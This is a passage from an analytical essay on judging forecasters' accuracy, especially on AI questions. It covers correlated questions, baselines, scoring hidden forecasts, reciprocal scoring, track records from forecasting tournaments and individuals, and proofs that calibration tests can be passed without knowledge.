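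Track records take longest to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones when the events are rare. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. People who say 0% will have better records than people who say 2% until it happens, which takes 50 years on average. Telling the two groups apart takes 784 independent questions, according to the formula above.

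### When the questions share a cause

All these numbers assume that the questions are independent, but AI questions often depend on the same few trends. Suppose the researcher makes 256 forecasts about benchmark scores, robot dexterity and coding tools, and gives each event a probability ten points higher than her rival does. If companies unexpectedly double their spending on computing power, many of the events may happen together, and she will look much more skilled than her rival. She will look less skilled if a chip shortage slows everyone down. Either way, her record mostly reflects luck about a single development.

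If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions carry as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, her 256 questions are worth 256/26.5, or about 10. Adding more barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/*r*, which is also 10. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how to rank chatbots by people's votes, derives the same limit from the other direction. As the correlation rises, the number of judgments needed to match a given independent sample becomes infinite. At a correlation of 0.1, the researcher could never show that she is better than someone who always says 50%. To be worth 256 independent questions, even an endless record would need a correlation below 0.004.

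The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and real questions don't all share one cause equally. If the 256 questions fall into 32 unrelated groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.1 only within each group, they are worth about 150 independent questions. Anyone scoring a record should therefore group the questions that depend on the same trend. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a standard correction for such groups in tests of language models, where several questions may be about the same passage.

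*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI systems that make forecasts, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this may overstate confidence in the difference between two systems. Its questions cover many subjects, which limits the problem. A forecaster who specializes in AI has less room to vary her questions. Adding questions about elections and oil prices would give her record more independent evidence, but a smaller share of it would be about AI.

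### Choosing the baseline

An average Brier score means little until readers know what somebody without special knowledge would have scored on the same questions. In a town where it rains one day in ten, anyone can average 0.09 by forecasting a 10% chance of rain every day. Where it rains on half of all days, forecasting 50% every day scores 0.25.

*Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* shows how misleading raw scores can be. It tests statistical methods for predicting whether a repeat of a scientific study will confirm the original finding. One method scored 0.193 on 31 philosophy experiments and another scored 0.226 on 18 economics experiments, where lower is better. The philosophy score was slightly worse than the score from stating the overall success rate every time, while the economics score was slightly better, despite being the higher of the two.

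Even insiders can forecast less accurately than such a baseline. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared the forecasts of doctors who led medical trials with the outcomes. On average, they gave their trials a 72% chance of closing on time, and 13% did. Their Brier score was 0.52, against 0.14 for a rule that relied on the overall rate. They were also too optimistic about whether a trial would achieve its main result, but they could tell promising trials from unpromising ones moderately well. They had useful private knowledge, but their optimism obscured it. The same may well be true of people who lead AI projects.

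Comparing a forecaster with a crowd of other forecasters is a more demanding test, because it takes the difficulty of each question into account. If the researcher scores 0.30 on a hard question where the crowd averages 0.40, she did well, but a score of 0.10 is poor on an easy question where the crowd averages 0.02. For this reason, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) standardises the scores on each question before averaging them. GJ Open, a public forecasting site, ranks people by their accuracy relative to others answering the same set of questions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

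The scorer has to compare the researcher's forecast with the crowd's forecast from the same day, since someone who answers the night before a deadline has an advantage over someone who answered a year earlier. If the researcher is well known, the crowd may copy her forecast and erase her lead, so the scorer should use the crowd's forecast from just before she published.

If a forecaster does better than the crowd, that doesn't show that her secret reasons helped. The crowd may have been slow to notice that benchmark scores were rising steadily, in which case extending the trend would have worked as well as her forecast. Her audience should also score a simple trend line that anyone could have drawn on the day she made it.

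A language model's forecast is another easy-to-get baseline for what public information supports. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* converts Brier scores to a scale on which always forecasting 50% earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. On ForecastBench, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 70.6%, and the best language models scored 67.9%. A forecaster whose question is itself sensitive should run the model on her own computer.

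The most direct test compares the researcher's two forecasts, 80% with her secret reason and 30% without it. If she publishes such a pair for many questions, anyone can score both sets and see how much her secret reasons improved her accuracy. When the gap is that wide and events she rates at 80% do happen about 80% of the time, about ten independent questions are enough to show the improvement. She could misstate the forecast without the secret reason, so it is better to get that one from a crowd or a model.

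The scorer should subtract the baseline's score from the forecaster's, whichever baseline is used. The baseline's score doesn't depend on her forecasts, so subtracting it preserves her incentive to be honest. MacKay warns that dividing by the baseline's score may weaken that incentive. No adjustment makes scores from two different sets of questions fully comparable.

### Scoring forecasts that must stay hidden

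Intelligence agencies have long made forecasts they couldn't publish, but few have tracked their accuracy. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) explains that important events in national security are rare, officials seldom state explicit probabilities, and the most important judgments are often classified.

Mandel and Barnes showed that outsiders can learn how accurate hidden forecasts are. They went through a unit's reports, had subject experts decide what had happened, and published the totals with a few examples edited to remove sensitive details. In 94% of the forecasts, the outcome judged more likely than not was the one that occurred. The published results did not reveal which countries most of the forecasts were about.

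Readers also had to trust the experts' rulings and the researchers' choice of which forecasts to include. About 20% of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, and another group, about 16%, used words such as "could" instead of a number. Mandel and Barnes left both groups out of the main result. When they counted the unclear outcomes as partly true or unknown, the score rose from 0.074 to 0.090, and when they treated the vague forecasts as 50%, it rose to 0.097. Their follow-up paper, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), covered 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code 2,013. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, but outsiders cannot tell how the other 1,609 would have scored.

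A forecaster can rule out that kind of gap by naming a scorer and sealing all her forecasts in one public list at the start. When the last question resolves, she reveals every forecast to the scorer, who counts any missing one as a complete miss, with a Brier score of 1. The scorer publishes only the number of forecasts, her average score, and the score of a baseline fixed in advance.

If the questions are public and only the probabilities are secret, she may not need a scorer. She could give a zero-knowledge proof that the probabilities behind the 200 listed hashes, compared with the 200 known outcomes, produce an average Brier score of 0.11. The proof would have to cover every hash on the list so that she couldn't leave out her failures. A Chainscore Labs guide for blockchain developers outlines a design for a similar system, which proves an accuracy score without revealing individual bets,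 but there is no evidence yet that AI forecasters could use it in practice. If the questions are secret too, someone who can read them still has to decide what happened.

A forecaster's published total score can reveal more than she intends. If she updates it after every question and it goes from 1.30 to 1.34 when an event happens, she must have given that event 80%, because (1 − 0.8)<sup>2</sup> = 0.04. If she publishes one total for all her questions and another for all except those on robotics, subtraction reveals her total for the robotics questions. A single total can also reveal her forecasts when it covers few questions. If two events both happened, the total is 0.05, and she always uses multiples of ten, she must have given one event 80% and the other 90%. She should publish rounded totals for large batches that don't overlap.

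This leak is often harmless because the events are over, but it matters if the old probabilities would show when she learned something or which of several approaches she had expected to work. Rounding also can't hide the overall result, and an excellent score on robotics questions will make rival laboratories pay closer attention to her next forecast.

### Reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve too late

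No scoring rule can be applied to a forecast about 2045 before 2045. Even a tournament that mixes long-term and short-term questions produces results slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions from a 2022 tournament had known outcomes when the institute reviewed the forecasts' accuracy.

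*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes grading forecasters against each other before the outcome is known. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other group to be careful and well informed, her best prediction of their median is her own estimate of the truth.

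The argument depends on that expectation. If three forecasters all expect one another to enter the first figure they find on Google, each does best by doing the same. Karger and colleagues show that, in a simple model, one participant whom everybody knows to be diligent is enough to rule out this outcome, if all of them expect careful research to lead to the same answer.

In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy under ordinary Brier-type scoring, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win the same prizes by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53 for ordinary scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's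 whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring.

That is encouraging, but the experiment was easier than the situations the method is meant for. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that participants were predicting the answers of a panel of superforecasters rather than their peers, and may have treated those answers as a stand-in for the truth. According to the same review, experts probably would not share private information under such a scheme.

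In a second study by Karger and colleagues, two teams, each of about a dozen excellent forecasters, estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, the participants' median forecasts of total deaths were too low. They predicted 280,000 deaths for 2020, when the actual figure was just under 379,000, and about 110,000 for 2021, when the figure had reached just under 317,000 by late September. Of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

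The method works badly when a forecaster's reasons are secret, because it rewards people for predicting what others will say. Suppose the researcher believes 80% and expects the other group, which doesn't know her training method, to say 30%. In Karger and colleagues' model, her best report is an average of the two figures, with the first weighted by how much she cares about the truth and the second by how much she cares about the prize. If the prize matters four times as much to her, she will say 40%, which leaves out most of what makes her forecast valuable.

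Karger and colleagues foresaw this problem. They give the example of a forecaster who has read an article in an uncommon language, and they propose using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Large teams don't solve the problem when the information is hazardous, because the researcher hopes that nobody on the other team will find her method, and anyone who did might also decide not to share it.

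The 2022 tournament used skill at predicting other people's forecasts as a stand-in for long-run accuracy. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst put it at 7%. That could mean that people who understand opposing arguments worry less, or only that people with ordinary views find it easier to guess what others think. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study of 175 forecasters in which closeness to the crowd's forecasts had a correlation of 0.44 with accuracy on other questions. But the study had only 11 questions, and closeness to the crowd was better at identifying weak forecasters than strong ones. It would also count against a forecaster with a good secret reason, who ought to be far from the crowd.

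Reciprocal scoring can still produce the public part of her forecast, the 30% that someone without her secret would give. A variant may also elicit the part that depends on her secret. Sempere mentions asking forecasters what another group will predict a year from now, though he warns that this adds work and another layer of indirection. If the researcher expects her method to become public within two years, she can forecast what the crowd will say in three. Her secret then helps her score because the crowd should also know it by then.

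## How well track records predict accuracy on AI questions

A good record is a reason to believe a new forecast only if the forecaster's skill carries over to the new question. Suppose the cooking-robot researcher has forecast elections, wars and oil prices for years, much more accurately than the crowd. Her audience still needs to know whether people with records like hers also forecast AI well, and whether having a secret reason makes them more accurate.

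### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters have this kind of record, and in 2022 they answered questions about AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages over four months. The rules rewarded both accuracy and explanations that helped other people forecast better. Participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

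Four of the questions that have since resolved were about AI's progress in mathematics and on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. AI did much better than most participants expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
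| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results depended on how fast large language models improved, so they are not independent evidence that the experts understood AI better. If they count as one surprise, they are about 2.8 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts.

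The experts' lead on AI may also be partly due to optimism, since experts who expect fast progress in their own field will look accurate whenever that field moves fast. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more.

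Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, so skill or effort mattered. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute notes that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

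Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a smaller contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. In the first year, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. By the second, the experts were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). So a record on AI questions may predict accuracy on such questions better than a record on world events does, though two benchmarks over two years are weak evidence.

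Steinhardt also registered his own reasoning in advance. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he graded the reasoning as well as the final numbers, which helps show whether an accurate forecast came from a good argument or from luck.

### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters came closer on benchmarks in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results with the median forecasts of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, who answered a survey around the end of 2024.

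| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

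The survey was still open when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record to 24%, so people who answered late had an advantage. The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. On Cybench, a hacking test, many respondents thought that companies would be reluctant to report high scores because the scores would attract scrutiny, but they overestimated that reluctance.

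Forecasters who expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected it later. Knowing a forecaster's general view of AI would therefore have helped little in predicting their accuracy over that year, at least within this group, which mostly expected fast progress.

The largest continuing source of such comparisons is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it surveys them roughly once a month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public, and plans to do so for three years. The institute had to correct its first report because it presented the answers to one question as the probability of a scenario, when the question had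 asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later describe events.

AI models nearly reached one of LEAP's end-of-2026 forecasts before the survey closed. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

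The superforecasters had changed their minds by then. Their median forecast for when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as the experts had. Their record may therefore be better evidence that they will notice a mistake than that they will get a new subject right the first time.

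AI's progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations that describe how fluids flow. Formal validation could take several years. If the solution is validated, the panel's 60% forecast will still earn a decent score, but it implied a 40% chance that even 15 years would not be enough.

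Benjamin Todd, who joined the LEAP panel, had given AI a 7% chance of managing it by the end of 2027. He reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts came closer but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

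Reviews like this one can exaggerate how cautious forecasters were, because they take place before many deadlines have passed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Halfway through the period, 25 have arrived and 75 are still open. A scorer who looks only at resolved questions counts 25 arrivals out of 25 and concludes that the forecaster was far too cautious.

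*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found this effect in data from Metaculus. Of the 2,018 events, only 35 had a scheduled date still in the future when the researchers collected the data, but those 35 visibly changed the measured calibration. The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament has the same problem. Forecasters had to predict the year in which AI would win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if AI had succeeded.

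Forecasts that were too high take longer to expose than forecasts that were too low, so scoring early biases the overall verdict towards finding that forecasts were too low. This bias can't explain every result. The 2025 survey scored every question at the end of the year, when the benchmark forecasts were roughly right and the revenue forecast was half the real figure. And if a benchmark passes the median forecast for December in April, that forecast was too low whatever happens afterwards.

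### Individual forecasters with public scores

Yudkowsky's critics complained that he had left too little in writing to score, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who defended him, has a substantial written record. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress. He had not yet worked at OpenAI and relied on public information. More than a year before ChatGPT, he anticipated models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports. He expected AI to play the board game Diplomacy at an expert level in 2025, but Meta's Cicero had already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate political territories, which hasn't happened to the degree he predicted.

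The story gives no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for it, and people singled it out after it had turned out well. Many others speculated about AI in 2021, and their worst guesses are now forgotten. Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test. He was already well known when he and several colleagues published it in April 2025, so readers singled it out before they knew how accurate it would be.

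*AI 2027* has done well so far. Events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, according to a review by its authors that Todd cites. At that pace, something the scenario places 24 months after publication would take between 27 and 34 months. The scenario described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecast, so a somewhat slower pace doesn't count against the forecast. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, though. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

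The scenario's most important claim, set mostly in 2027, is that AI systems will take over AI research and progress will then accelerate enormously. Two good scenarios in a row are a reason to listen to Kokotajlo, but they tested his sense of how existing trends would continue, and this claim is about a departure from those trends.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, has a record with clearer numbers. She came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, even though she registered her forecasts about a week before the o3 announcement. By her own account, she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too low on revenue, forecasting $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. With so many participants and only about ten resolved questions, her high rank could have been luck, so the result needed a repeat.

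In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, would be 169 at the end of the year. The record then was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Extending that trend to December also gives about 169. If she had claimed a secret reason for her forecast, even an exact hit would not have supported it, because the trend alone gave the same figure.

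She also gave five tasks about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by December and five harder ones about 20%, so she expected AI to manage roughly four of the easier tasks and one of the harder. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her own review in August, counts two of the easier tasks as clearly done. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. A simple visual novel was probably within reach too and a short film seemed close, but there was no known example of an AI organising a child's birthday party.

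AI systems were still far from being able to plan a wedding, one of the harder tasks. Another was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theory journal. AI systems had proved results good enough for such a paper, but several people told her that the systems could not explain the results well enough to write it alone. She called the forecast beaten "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. An independent judge who followed her wording might have left the forecast unresolved.

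Cotra had also forecast that by December METR would report a model with a 50% success rate on 24-hour software tasks, and by early March she thought this was clearly too cautious. She estimated that AI was reaching her ten milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Judged as yes-or-no forecasts for December, though, the milestones were on course for about the four and one she expected, so her probabilities could turn out to be well calibrated even though she had underestimated the speed of progress. She also pointed out that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Any track record on AI questions that relies on clear resolution criteria may have this weakness, because it leaves out the messy work that is hardest to score.

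### Whether secret information improves accuracy

In Todd's comparison, AI company leaders came closest to the truth. He suggests that someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Their access to unreleased models may have helped them, but they also profit from optimism, and they were forecasting in a period when nearly every optimist was right. If progress had stalled, the same forecasts would have looked like marketing. To separate the effect of private information from that of optimism, someone would have to find questions on which that information gave the leaders reason to expect slower progress than outsiders did, and check whether they said so.

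Intelligence agencies have a longer history of forecasting from secret evidence. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found that its analysts were accurate but underconfident. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The underconfidence was worse on questions that mattered more for policy. These results show that people can forecast well while their evidence stays hidden, but not that the hidden evidence helped, since nobody without access to it answered the same questions.

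Published technology forecasts have sometimes done much worse. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* followed 40 technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had named as breakthroughs and found that only four passed $10 billion in sales within 10 to 15 years. It suggests that intelligence analysts do better because they must answer for their forecasts. That is plausible, but the magazine was listing exciting inventions, not assigning probabilities, and $10 billion is a high bar.

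A direct comparison of forecasters with and without access to secret information took place in the United States. By 2010, intelligence employees with access to top-secret material could bet on world events in a classified prediction market, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*. In 2011, IARPA, an intelligence research agency, launched a public forecasting tournament in which university teams competed for four years. The most successful team was the Good Judgment Project, and some of its questions were also on the classified market.

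A newspaper columnist then wrongly reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. The claim spread widely and is still popular, but the winning forecasts did not come from top forecasters alone, and they were not compared with those of individual analysts.

The actual comparison was between the classified market's prices and the project's best method for combining forecasts, which used thousands of ordinary participants and several dozen superforecasters. The project's average Brier score was 0.15, about 35% lower than the market's 0.23 (lower is better). Good Judgment's *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* acknowledges that the company's website had added to the confusion. Good Judgment has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate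 than any individual analyst.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the consultancy Arb Research, argues that much of the gap came from how each side combined its forecasts. Few people traded on the classified market, and thinly traded markets are slow to reflect what their traders know. When the outsiders also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the insiders, but a simple average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse than the classified market. The agencies might have closed part of the gap by applying the project's formula to their own analysts' estimates.

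So access to secrets gave the insiders no visible advantage when both sides used markets. That is still an uncomfortable result for anyone who asks to be trusted because they have secret information. One possible explanation is that the tournament's questions gave secrets little chance to help. The questions had to be ones that anybody could resolve in public, such as whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before a certain date, and newspapers cover those well. They also covered the whole world, while most analysts specialise. An analyst who had read an intercepted order to fuel the missile would have had a large advantage on that question but not on the hundreds of others.

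The market may not represent ordinary intelligence work either. A 2018 study found that its forecasts were more accurate than those in intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell* (2019) replies that the market's users had chosen to take part, which probably attracted people who were good with numbers. They also received clear feedback on their accuracy. An analyst writing for an impatient minister may have no chance to revise the report. Agencies may also fail to use some of what they know. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the profession's rules for good analysis came from the opinions of respected insiders, have had little testing, and may be making its judgments worse.

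The cooking-robot researcher's secret is more like the fuelling order than a general security clearance, because it bears on one question and, if it is good, should greatly improve her forecast of that question. The tournament's results are a reason to doubt someone who claims to be better at forecasting AI in general because she works in a laboratory, but a weaker reason to doubt someone who says she knows one specific thing. A specific secret may never come up twice, though, so she can't build a record of using it. Her audience has to judge her by how often her earlier specific secrets led her to a better forecast than the public evidence did. A record of paired forecasts, made with and without each secret, would measure this.

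### From months to decades

Nearly all the scores above come from questions that resolved within about three years. Even a deliberate effort to collect AI forecasts produces results slowly. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, some with horizons of more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. Anyone who trusts a forecast about 2040 has to assume that skill at forecasting one year ahead extends to forecasting fourteen years ahead.

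There are reasons to doubt that track records predict accuracy on AI questions. Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the Good Judgment Project, found in earlier work that experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance about five years out. In 2015 he wrote that he knew of no evidence that anyone could forecast such questions ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses.

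Tetlock and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2023. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Sempere reports that the experts' Brier score at 25 years was 0.07 and comments that this "isn't terrible".

The score is hard to judge without a baseline, because borders seldom move and few countries build nuclear weapons. If such events happened 7.6% of the time, someone who always said 7.6% would also score 0.07. The specialists' lead over generalists is better evidence of skill, because both groups faced the same questions. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave long-range forecasting a fair chance. AI capabilities change fast, so the study is only mildly encouraging for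 25-year forecasts of them.

Forecasters may even learn the wrong lesson from short-term success. Sempere points out that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for questions about the next six months but may be a bad one for the next ten years. A forecaster can absorb it from years of feedback without noticing. Good forecasters also disagree. Samotsvety, which Sempere belonged to, expected AI to transform the world sooner than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. Both groups had excellent records, so an audience that trusts whoever has a good record must still choose between them.

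Sempere also quotes the programmer Dan Luu's review of long-range predictions by well-known futurists. Those who applied one big idea to every subject did badly, even when the idea was right. The more accurate ones knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from their past errors. When a forecaster hides her reasoning, outsiders cannot easily judge how well she knows her subject. But she can show how she learns by publishing what she got wrong in old forecasts once the reasoning behind those forecasts has become common knowledge.

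### From ordinary questions to rare and dangerous ones

The forecasts that people have most reason to hide often concern disasters, such as an AI system that helps someone start an epidemic. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so neither the worried nor the unworried had a clearly better record. This result is discouraging but not conclusive, because 38 questions measure individual skill poorly, and many of them concerned slow-moving quantities that have little to do with catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute expects more questions to resolve in 2030.

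Forecasts that are accurate overall can still be inaccurate on the questions that matter most. A study of about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms found that the stated probabilities generally matched outcomes across 12 subjects but were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026).

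AI systems that make forecasts face the same uncertainty. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best of them now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Nobody yet knows how quickly their accuracy declines on other kinds, such as conditional questions. For example, "Will this model help someone build a weapon if the company releases it without safeguards?" never resolves if the company keeps the safeguards.

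Part of a dangerous question sometimes resolves. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most experts expected this after 2030, but a model had already done it in early 2025. The median expert also thought reaching this threshold would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. Ten years without such an epidemic would barely help decide between those figures, because that outcome is only about 1.13 times as likely at 0.3% a year as at 1.5%.

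The experts' forecast about the test was too slow, which is a reason to doubt their dates for biological capabilities. But it is almost no evidence that their estimate of the harm was too low, because they could know a lot about how epidemics start and still misjudge how fast language models improve.

Estimates of wider catastrophe differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) notes that experts on the LEAP panel saw a 0.3% chance that a catastrophe related to AI would happen by 2030, rising to 2% for 2050, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25%. These are different events, but even if both figures referred to the same event by 2050, reaching that year without a catastrophe would favour the 2% estimate over the 25% estimate by a factor of only 1.3.

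A forecaster who fears a disaster can earn more trust by splitting her forecast into steps. She might give separate probabilities that a model will pass the virology test by a certain month, that companies will release such a model without safeguards, and that someone will then use it to cause an epidemic. The early steps can resolve within a year or two, and several such forecasts would show whether she understands how fast the capability is growing. Her audience would still have to rely on an argument for the last step, about what people do once the capability exists.

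## Ways to game a track record, and whether betting money helps

Cotra, Kokotajlo and the tournament forecasters were presumably trying to be right. A forecaster who only wants a good record can choose questions, accounts and probabilities to improve her score, and in theory she may not need to know anything about the subject.

### Passing a test in ignorance

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still give daily chances of rain that become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, if she chooses them partly at random. They treat forecasting as a game against an adversary who controls the weather. If she doesn't randomize, the adversary can work out each forecast in advance and prevent calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. If she tosses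 a coin to choose between 45% and 55%, the adversary can't predict her forecast even if he knows about the coin, so this strategy no longer works.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof using the minimax theorem, a result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A forecaster who knew the process that produced the weather, including any role of chance, could be calibrated by announcing the true probability each day. The minimax theorem implies that a player who can randomise does as well by choosing her strategy first as by responding to an opponent whose strategy she knows. So one randomised method must be calibrated against all weather. The proof assumes a fixed number of days and a limited list of permitted probabilities. Hart shows that *N*<sup>3</sup> days are enough to keep the calibration error to 1/*N*, so 1,000 days are enough for an error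 of ten percentage points.

Harder tests don't necessarily help. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers any test that looks at a list of forecasts and outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. Suppose that a true expert, who announces the real probabilities, passes with a chance of at least 1 − *ε* however the events arise. Let *F* stand for the forecaster's randomised methods and *P* for the processes that could generate the events. Then

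max<sub>*F*</sub> min<sub>*P*</sub> Pr(pass) = min<sub>*P*</sub> max<sub>*F*</sub> Pr(pass) ≥ 1 − *ε*.

The right-hand side describes a forecaster who knows the process and can announce its probabilities, while the left-hand side describes one who must choose her method without knowing the process. The minimax theorem makes the two sides equal, so an ignorant forecaster has a method that passes at least as reliably as the true expert does in the worst case.

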